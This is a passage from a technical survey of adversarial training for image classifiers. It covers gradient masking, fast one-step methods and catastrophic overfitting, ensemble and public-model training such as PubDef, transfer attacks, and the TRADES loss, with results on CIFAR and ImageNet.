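At δ = 0 the slope is −0.1, so FGSM moves left to −1, where the loss is 0.1. On the right, the loss dips slightly until δ = 0.2, then rises with a slope of 1.9 to its maximum of 1.5 at δ = 1, fifteen times the loss FGSM found. Taking more steps from the same starting point doesn't help, since they all go left. This failure, in which adversarial examples exist but following the gradient doesn't find them, is called gradient masking.

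A random start can avoid the gradient masking. Following the gradient from any point above 0.2 leads to δ = 1. A starting point drawn uniformly from the interval is above 0.2 with probability 0.8/2 = 0.4, so the probability that ten independent restarts all miss this region is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Tramèr and colleagues built a one-step attack on this idea, called R+FGSM. It spends part of the budget, α, on moving every value up or down at random, and the rest on a gradient step from the new point:

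$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)).$$

Here 𝒩(0, I) is a vector of independent normal random numbers, and the attack keeps only their signs. In the one-dimensional example with α = 0.5, the random step lands on +0.5 half the time, and the gradient step then reaches the maximum. With α = 0.1, the random step never gets past 0.2, so the attack always fails.

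They tested the network of Kurakin and colleagues with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2, using the least-likely-class version of each attack. The figures are error rates on ImageNet.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 after one-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
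| One gradient step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Perturbations from two other undefended networks raised the trained network's error to about 35%, compared with only 26.6% under the white-box attack. An attacker who knows the parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the lower white-box error is a sign of masking. Of the two networks, only the trained one made more errors after a random step followed by a gradient step than after two gradient steps, which means its gradient at the original image was a worse guide for the attack than a random direction.

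Further measurements rule out two other explanations. The average gradient was larger after adversarial training (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not gone flat around the images. Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks, so training had weakened the attack itself and the network had not merely memorised what one-step perturbations look like. These perturbations caused 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

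Tramèr and colleagues responded by adding perturbations computed on other, fixed models, whose gradients the network being trained cannot distort. Their MNIST network trained on R+FGSM examples alone reached over 90% accuracy against R+FGSM but only 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

### Free and fast adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, found a way to avoid the extra passes. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the parameters can also produce the gradient for the input with almost no extra computation, so their method updates the parameters and the perturbation at the same time. Because this gives only one attack step per update, they train on the same batch m times in a row, so that the perturbation builds up over m steps, and divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation constant. The next batch starts from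 the perturbation left over from the previous one.

On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Accuracy against 20-step PGD was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for the network trained with seven-step PGD. The perturbation always lags one parameter update behind, but this evidently did little harm.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the method did not depend on the repetition. A perturbation left over from one batch is unrelated to the images in the next, so its main effect might be to start the attack away from the clean image. They went back to plain FGSM and added a uniformly random starting point in the ball. They also shortened training with a learning rate that rises and then falls, and with lower-precision arithmetic. All the CIFAR-10 networks below used these speed-ups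 and were tested against 50-step PGD with ten restarts at 8/255.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
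| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues describe the method as being as effective as PGD training. That holds against the older published PGD figure of 45.8%, but PGD training with the same speed-ups did 4.6 points better. They did show that one-step training can produce real robustness. On small MNIST networks, an exact solver, which is unaffected by masked gradients, proved 96.8% of test images safe at ε = 0.1 after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

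The method resembles R+FGSM, which had failed. Over ten runs of R+FGSM training on MNIST, Wong and colleagues measured an average robust accuracy of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the 18.0% from Tramèr and colleagues was one result among widely varying ones. Starting from a point drawn uniformly from the whole ball raised the average to 72.9%, and also taking a full-sized step raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

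### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from networks that had been robust earlier in training. Wong and colleagues called this sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked it in a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing only against the training attack would have shown an improvement.

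They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it, averaged over images. Alignment is 1 when the loss is linear inside the ball, which is when FGSM is exact, and near 0 when the two gradients are almost at right angles. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch as the network moved from a robust solution to the degenerate one. Randomly initialised networks start with high alignment, 0.85 in this case, which explains why one-step training works at first.

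The collapse can happen even in a small, shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

The random start only raises the perturbation budget at which training fails. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and the version with a random start worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 that version also ended with 0% robust accuracy.

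### Why noise helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the perturbations more varied. Without it, a step of size ε from the clean image puts every value of the perturbation at the edge of its range, so the network never trains on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on ten-step PGD perturbations with every value pushed to the edge. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the network doesn't need training on the values in between.

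They proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the perturbation is typically about 7/255 per value. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start performed about as well, at 45.4% against 45.6%, when they stopped both runs before any collapse.

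This explanation also turned out to be incomplete. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which adds noise of up to 2ε in either direction, more than the budget allows, then takes a full FGSM step and skips the projection. At ε = 8, a pixel value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 76 to 124. These perturbations are larger than those of plain FGSM, yet N-FGSM avoided the collapse at budgets where earlier one-step methods had failed. Larger steps without noise still led to collapse. With N-FGSM, the loss surface around the images stayed smooth, so it seems likely that keeping the loss nearly linear near the data prevents the collapse, and that both shorter steps and strong noise can achieve this.

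Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, encourages linearity directly by adding a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but training is about three times as slow as with plain FGSM because the penalty requires differentiating through gradients. N-FGSM matched or exceeded its robustness with a third of the computation. de Jorge and colleagues also had trouble tuning GradAlign on a wider network, and found no competitive setting for a dataset of house numbers at budgets of 6/255 or more. *SORA* lists other fixes that adapt the step size during training, in one case separately for each image.

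The collapse is still hard to predict. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it with a random start but not with plain FGSM, whereas de Jorge and colleagues saw the reverse. The disagreement may be due to chance, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds, which would have taken too much computation.

### Catching it in time

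The simplest safeguard is to run a multi-step attack during training. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy dropped. This kept the plain FGSM run in their table from ending with a collapsed model, but the run reached only 38.9% robust and 71.1% clean accuracy because the collapse came before training was finished.

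Monitoring requires a strong enough attack, because a weak one can make a collapsed network look robust. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that after a collapse, accuracy against three small PGD steps rose to 86%, although ten steps still broke the network. Pan also saved the network every few dozen batches and found an earlier warning in the cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. An epoch in these experiments has about 380 batches, so logging once per epoch can easily miss the decline.

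### Newer explanations

Pan also asked why training does not undo the collapse. Pan kept a running average of the network's weights, moving it 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after every batch. When the current weights' accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, the averaged weights' accuracy stayed at 44–46%. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan concluded that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

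The flat path fits Tramèr and colleagues' account, in which robust and degenerate networks can have equally low training losses. It is harder to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's observation that FGSM accuracy doubled, which looks like a large gain for the training objective. Pan's loss function may explain part of the difference, because it uses strong label smoothing and so is lowest when the network leaves some probability on wrong labels. With ten classes and the usual formula, such a loss cannot go below about 1.4, while uniform guessing gives 2.3, so even a large improvement in accuracy changes it only moderately.

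Pan resets the network to its averaged weights when accuracy against ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying training method, which penalises differences between outputs on clean and perturbed images, collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. In one run, the 8-point threshold gave a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, while a 10-point threshold triggered the reset one epoch later and gave 7.9%. The reset did not prevent plain FGSM training from failing, because the averaged weights eventually drift too. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%, and that one run lost its robustness on the test images while accuracy on the held-out images stayed high.

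Other recent work describes what a collapsed network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. In this comparison, the one-step perturbation acts as the pattern, much as in label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. This loss may just as easily be a consequence of the collapse as a cause.

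### When one step is enough

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one-step and multi-step training performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10 at small perturbation budgets, up to 6/255.

Pan and Yao (2026) provide the best comparison at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. In *FastAT Benchmark*, they trained small residual networks with over twenty methods, using the same number of epochs and no extra data. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet), as well as training time on CIFAR-10. The row for Pan's method comes from a later paper by Pan that uses the same protocol. NuAT penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs, and LIET removes label information from the perturbations.

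| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| Pan's method with reset | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |
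| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

Pan and Yao tested each network at its best epoch, before any collapse, so plain FGSM scores above zero. They conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The fair comparison is with PGD with averaged weights, since the one-step methods also used averaging. LIET came within half a point of it on all three datasets in well under half the time, and Pan's method matched it on CIFAR-10 and scored slightly higher on the other two. Pan helped develop both LIET and the newest method, as well as the benchmark, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

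A one-step method's results on one dataset don't reliably predict its results on another. In the original benchmark, NuAT was the best one-step method on CIFAR-10 and the worst on the two harder datasets. Pan had to cut one of the penalty weights by more than two thirds when moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, because the original setting reduced robust accuracy to 11.2%. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness (2026)* still lists catastrophic overfitting as a risk for many fast methods.

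At larger budgets, PGD training gives clearly better robustness. With ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start reached 22.2% robust accuracy even when Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped it before the collapse, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD. N-FGSM does not collapse at this budget, but de Jorge and colleagues found that its gap to ten-step PGD also widens as the budget grows. Two-step PGD training collapsed at the larger budgets too, so it is not a safe compromise. For a budget of 8/255 or less, a recent one-step method is a reasonable choice if the developer tests the model every epoch with at least ten steps of PGD on held-out images and is able to repeat a failed run.

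## Training on adversarial examples from fixed models

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy for gradient masking. It takes most of the training perturbations from other networks. They designed it for large datasets such as ImageNet, where nobody had made PGD training work by 2017.

### The procedure

1. Choose a few static source models, which are networks that someone has already trained for the same task and whose parameters stay frozen.
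2. For each batch, pick one model at random from a list containing the static sources and the network in training.
3. Use that model to compute a one-step perturbation, towards the class it considers least likely, for half of the images in the batch. Replace those images with the perturbed versions.
4. Update the network in training on the whole batch, with the original labels.

A static model's gradient at a given image never changes, so a designer with enough storage can compute the gradients for the whole training set once and reuse them. With two static sources, only about one batch in three then needs an extra forward-backward pass for the attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the models in memory, which forced them to use smaller batches. Their Inception v3 needed 280 epochs, compared with 187 for ordinary one-step adversarial training, partly because the batches were smaller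 and partly because the examples from the static models were harder.

The word "ensemble" refers only to the models that supply the training attacks. The finished defence is a single network, and the other models can be discarded after training. The published networks usually labelled "ens3" and "ens4" are each one Inception v3, and the number in the label is how many models supplied perturbations, including the network itself. The fixed sources for "ens3" were an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet, and "ens4" added an Inception ResNet v2, a more accurate relative of Inception v3. The labels are easy to misread. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025), for instance, describes the networks as ensembles of three and four adversarially trained Inception v3 models.

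### Why fixed sources reduce masking

In one-step training, the parameters θ affect the loss in two ways, because they determine both how the network scores the perturbed image and which perturbation the attack finds. The degenerate solution exploits the second. With a perturbation δ_S from a static source S, the training loss is

$$L(\theta,\, x + \delta_S,\, y),$$

and δ_S does not depend on θ. The network can lower this loss only by classifying the perturbed image better.

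In the one-dimensional example of gradient masking, the loss was high at δ = 1, but the gradient at the image pointed towards δ = −1. The gradient of a source model without that distortion might well point towards δ = 1. The network would then train on the high-loss point even though its own gradient pointed the other way.

Training still rewards masking somewhat, since the network generates a third or a quarter of the attacks it trains on. Tramèr and colleagues measured the remaining masking by dividing the loss from a one-step attack by the loss from a strong iterative attack, so a lower ratio means more masking. The ratio was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3, 7% after one-step adversarial training, and 13% and 18% for the networks with two and three static sources. On the ensemble-trained networks, two gradient steps also did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step,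 as expected when gradients are informative.

Another measurement was the number of mutually perpendicular perturbations, all roughly aligned with the gradient, that fooled the network at a given image. At the larger budgets, the network from one-step training had none for about 80% of the images, so its gradient was useless to an attacker there, but it had more than 90 for most of the others. After ensemble training, only a small fraction of images had many such perturbations.

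### The theorem and its condition

Tramèr and colleagues supported the method with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from data of one kind and have to work on data of another. Here the training data come from the static attacks, and the new data come from a future attacker who has no access to the network. Informally, a network that withstands the static attacks will also have limited error against the future attacker, provided that this attacker is not much stronger, on average, than the static ones. With high probability,

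$$R(h, \mathcal{A}^*) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h, \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}) + \mathrm{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) + r_N.$$

The left side is the expected loss of network h on the future attacker's images. The first term on the right is its average loss on the static attacks during training, and r_N stands for terms that shrink as the number of training examples N grows.

The middle term, the discrepancy, measures how different the static attacks are from the future attack. Any two networks of the chosen architecture agree on some fraction of the images from a static attack and some fraction of the images from the future attacker. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these fractions for any pair of networks, averaged over the static attacks. If two networks agree on 90% of one set and 60% of the other, the discrepancy is at least 0.3, and on a loss scale from 0 to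 1 the bound then allows the future attacker to raise the loss by 0.3.

This bound is probably too loose to guarantee anything for deep networks. These networks are so flexible that, if two attacks leave recognisably different traces, some pair of networks could agree on almost every image from one attack and disagree on almost every image from the other. The discrepancy would then be close to 1, its maximum. It is also impossible to compute the discrepancy for an attack that does not exist yet. The theorem is useful mainly because it makes the method's assumption explicit.

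### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues tested transfer with three networks that were not used in training, an Inception v4 and two ResNets. They ran five attack algorithms on each of these networks and on all three together, which gave 20 attacks. The table shows error rates at ε = 16/256, and the last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of the 20 attacks.

| Network | Training | Clean images | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
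|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two static sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three static sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
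| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two static sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training reduced the worst transfer error to 27.0%, compared with 44.4% without a defence and 34.5% with standard one-step adversarial training. It raised the clean error by only 0.6 percentage points over the undefended network.

Adding a third static source, which brought the total number of perturbation sources to four, lowered the worst transfer error of Inception v3 by only 0.6 points. With 10,000 test images, chance moves such a figure by about half a point. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit comes from decoupling the attack from the network in training, and two static sources already provide most of that. The third source did reduce masking further. The "ens4" network is the only adversarially trained one in the table with a higher error under the white-box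 attack than under transfer, as one would expect without masking. It was also weaker against that white-box attack, partly because it had trained on fewer of its own perturbations.

Their experiments on MNIST, at ε = 0.3, gave similar but less consistent results. For one convolutional network, a single static source cut the worst transfer error from 10.8% to 6.6%, and three sources cut it to 6.5%. For another, the error fell from 29.3% to 17.2% with one source and 14.5% with three. A fully connected network's error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one source but fell to 29.8% with three.

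Ensemble training does not protect against a white-box attacker who takes several steps. These attacks succeeded about as often as they had against the earlier network from one-step training, which kept only about 3% accuracy. Ensemble training lowers the loss at a few points per image, each one gradient step away and computed from one of the sources. An iterative attack follows the finished network's own loss to points that were not computed from any source. Tramèr and colleagues argued that this weakness matters against an attacker without access to the parameters only if iterative perturbations transfer between networks, and in 2017 they transferred poorly. The strongest attack in their transfer tests was plain FGSM.

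### The 2017 competition

A competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS soon provided a harder test. Google Brain organised it because a defence that withstands its own designers' attacks may still fail against one they did not anticipate, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Independent teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. They used new photographs labelled with ImageNet's classes and kept 5,000 of them secret for the final. They scored each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks.

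The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 submissions in the first development round, where it scored 95.3% and the runner-up 89.9%. These scores are not comparable with the ImageNet results above because the images were deliberately easy, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly without any attack. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so other teams could attack it with full knowledge of its parameters, but most of the final defences still built on it.

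The final winner among 107 teams used denoisers, networks that try to remove the perturbation before classification. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the entry, which placed a separate denoiser in front of each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' outputs. Two of the classifiers came from ensemble adversarial training. The entry faced 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a particular one.

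Its average score was also 95.3%, but its accuracy against the most damaging attack was only 11.8%. The best defence by this measure changed each image randomly before passing it to the released Inception ResNet v2, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. In an average over 156 attacks, one attack that cuts accuracy from 95% to 12% lowers a defence's score by only about half a point. A real attacker who knew of that attack would use it every time, so the minimum accuracy measures security better.

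### Stronger transfer attacks

The competition's attack tracks showed that iterative attacks could transfer to other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe the method that won both tracks. They had noticed that a plain iterative attack becomes less effective against other networks as it takes more steps. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the attack follows small irregularities in the source network's loss and ends at a weak spot that other networks do not share.

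Their attack keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{t+1}).$$

Dividing by the gradient's ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps a single large gradient from dominating the running total. The constant μ sets how much of the old total the attack keeps at each step. At μ = 1, the value they used, it keeps all of it. Suppose the rescaled gradient for one pixel value is, in some small unit, 3, then −1, then 2. A plain iterative attack moves the value up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the momentum attack moves it up all three times.

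Dong and colleagues also attacked several networks at once by averaging the networks' scores for each class, since an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They held out each of the three ensemble-trained ImageNet networks in turn and attacked it with images computed on the other two plus four ordinary networks. At ε = 16, the momentum attack fooled the held-out network on 23.3% to 40.3% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 9.9% to 18.7% without momentum. Tramèr and colleagues had seen no gain from attacking three networks together, but all three were undefended, and including sources that resemble the target probably helps.

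Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, addressed the overfitting differently. At each step, with probability one half, their attack randomly resizes the image and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many slightly different versions of the image, so it depends less on the peculiarities of one network. The runner-up in the defence track had used the same random resizing and padding to protect a network.

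The first three rows below come from their experiments, again with six sources and one held-out target, at ε = 15. The last row comes from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), which used only two ordinary networks, Inception v3 and v4, as sources. All figures are success rates against ensemble-trained networks.

| Attack | Inception v3 "ens3" | Inception v3 "ens4" | Inception ResNet v2 |
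|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 12.9% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| With momentum | 22.8% | 26.1% | 15.8% |
| With momentum and input diversity | 44.6% | 44.5% | 39.4% |
| Multi-scale attack from 2025 | 89.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |

The 2025 attack used no defended network as a source, yet it succeeded most of the time. The robustness measured in 2017 therefore depended heavily on how poorly that year's attacks transferred.

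In results from the competition, Xie and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 73.0% against three leading defences and three baseline networks, but the models they used to compute the attack included all three baselines. The average was about 51% against the three leading defences alone, and the rate was 20.0% against the winning denoiser.

Tramèr and colleagues have since amended their abstract to warn that more elaborate transfer attacks can reduce their models' accuracy. A section added in April 2020 reports that an attack by Wu and colleagues, which exploits the gradients that pass through a network's skip connections, cut the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 to 22% at ε = 16/255. The worst of the original 20 transfer attacks had left it at 73%. The newer attacks do not meet the theorem's condition because they are much stronger than the one-step attacks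 that the network trained on.

The added section also says that multi-step adversarial training, which others had by then scaled to ImageNet, had superseded ensemble training against both white-box and transfer attacks. The three networks from 2017 are still common targets in papers on new transfer attacks, including both of the 2025 papers cited here. *RobustBlack* (2024) criticises the wider practice of testing such attacks mainly on weak defences, and reports that conclusions about which attacks transfer best do not hold against stronger defences. A 90% success rate against an ensemble-trained Inception v3 is therefore poor evidence of how a modern defence would perform.

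### Training against public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) returns to the idea with a narrower goal, which is to defend against an attacker who downloads a public model for the same task, runs a known attack on it and submits the result to the target. This attacker cannot see the target's parameters, train a model or send the target large numbers of queries. Tramèr and colleagues had allowed their attacker to train a network on similar data, so the newer threat model is easier to defend against.

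Under these assumptions the attacker chooses from a finite menu of public models and attack algorithms, which makes the problem a game. Sitawarin and colleagues began with four public models and PGD as the only algorithm. If the defender trains four networks, one against each source, and then picks among them at random with the best possible probabilities, the expected accuracy is 73.0% against an attacker who also plays optimally. A single network trained against all four sources did far better, with accuracies between 90.4% and 96.3% on the four attacks. Its training objective is

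$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(\theta, x_i, y)\Big],$$

where x_i is the image after the i-th attack and π_i is the weight of that attack. Giving all attacks equal weight worked well, and in practice it was usually enough to draw one attack at random at each training step. Unlike ensemble adversarial training, the method uses multi-step perturbations and takes none from the network in training.

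The choice of sources mattered more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues grouped public models by how they had been trained: normally, against ℓ∞ perturbations, against perturbations of limited Euclidean length (ℓ₂), or against natural corruptions such as blur and noise. They used one source from each group, leaving out the ℓ₂ group on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for lack of public models. On CIFAR-10, removing the ℓ₂ source lowered robust accuracy by 28.5 points, and removing the corruption source lowered it by 31.7. Going from 4 sources to 8, 12 or 24 raised robust accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. The extra source may also have done so little in 2017 because all the static sources then were ordinarily trained networks.

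The tests used 264 attacks, made by running 11 attack algorithms on each of 24 public models. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most successful of these attacks.

| Dataset | No defence | Best white-box adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

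The networks from white-box adversarial training were the most robust public ones with the same architectures as PubDef's. In this setting PubDef beats them by 18 to 27 points and keeps most of the clean accuracy that they lose. Attacking four public models together worked no better than using the best single source model.

PubDef trained against only three or four of the 264 attacks, and the others lowered its accuracy by less than two points on the CIFAR datasets and by 7.6 points on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable perturbations share a few directions. As some evidence for this, they found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained models resembled one another more than perturbations from different groups did.

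The robust accuracies are somewhat too high, because each is the accuracy under the single attack that was most effective across the whole test set. An attacker who could try several of the 264 attacks on the same image would succeed more often. The history of ensemble adversarial training is another reason for caution, since networks trained that way also held up well against every transfer attack in their first evaluation.

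The training itself takes little compute. The designer computes the perturbations once, which takes as much compute as 16 epochs of white-box adversarial training, and each epoch after that takes a fifth as much as a white-box epoch. Fifty epochs, including the initial computation, therefore take as much compute as 26 white-box epochs. Training a second network for fifty epochs on the same stored perturbations would take only as much as 10.

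### Who faces this attacker

A white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. PubDef also does badly against an attacker who can query it repeatedly. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it with the Square attack, which needs only the network's outputs. After 1,000 queries per image, PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for white-box adversarial training. Adding a small amount of random noise to each query, an existing defence against such attacks, raised PubDef's accuracy to 79.8% and adversarial training's to 78.9%. The noise also lowered accuracy on clean images, which cut PubDef's lead there from eleven points to about four.

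The method therefore suits an owner who keeps the parameters secret and can limit or disrupt repeated queries. Sitawarin and colleagues give authentication and malware detection as examples, because one failed attempt may expose the attacker. Query attacks may also be less dangerous in practice than published success rates suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that they work less well on commercial cloud services than in research papers, where common experimental mistakes inflate the results.

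Secrecy about the training data matters too. An attacker who can collect similar data, or label it with the target model's outputs, can train a source model that the defender has never seen, and Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that attacks built on such a model might get past their defence. Owners who publish their models or ship them in software that customers can take apart have to assume that attackers will obtain the parameters, so they need white-box adversarial training even though it lowers clean accuracy.

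## Improving the result: loss, overfitting, data and scale

PGD training is the starting point for a model owner who has to assume that attackers have white-box access. It gave Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network 45.8% robust accuracy and 87.3% clean accuracy. By 2024, the best network reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. Most of that gain came from stopping training at the right time, using far more training images and using larger networks, while better loss functions contributed little.

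### A loss with an adjustable penalty

PGD training uses only perturbed images, so it gives the designer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added that control. They split the robust error, which is the share of images on which an attacker can force a wrong answer, into two parts:

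$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error, ℛ_nat, is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error, ℛ_bdy, is the share that it classifies correctly but that some allowed perturbation pushes across a decision boundary.

Both parts are counts, which have no useful gradient, so training needs smooth substitutes. Cross-entropy on the clean image can replace the natural error. For the boundary error the label is unnecessary, because a correctly classified image crosses a boundary exactly when its perturbed prediction differs from its clean one. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalised the largest difference between the two predictions. Their method, TRADES, minimises

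$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists agree and grows as they move apart. For two classes, they proved that a loss of this form gives an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound holds for every possible dataset. The version for more classes is an extension by analogy.

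Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. Network A gives it a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. Network B is less confident on the clean image but steadier, with 0.7 and 0.65. Their clean losses are 0.22 and 0.36, and their divergences are 0.092 and 0.006. Network A has the lower total loss at β = 1, with 0.31 against 0.36, but network B has the lower total at β = 6, with 0.39 against 0.77.

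TRADES uses PGD to find the perturbation that maximises the divergence. PGD starts from the clean image plus a tiny amount of random noise, because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean image and its gradient there is zero. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
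|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. Increasing it further to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5 points but adds only 6 points of robust accuracy.

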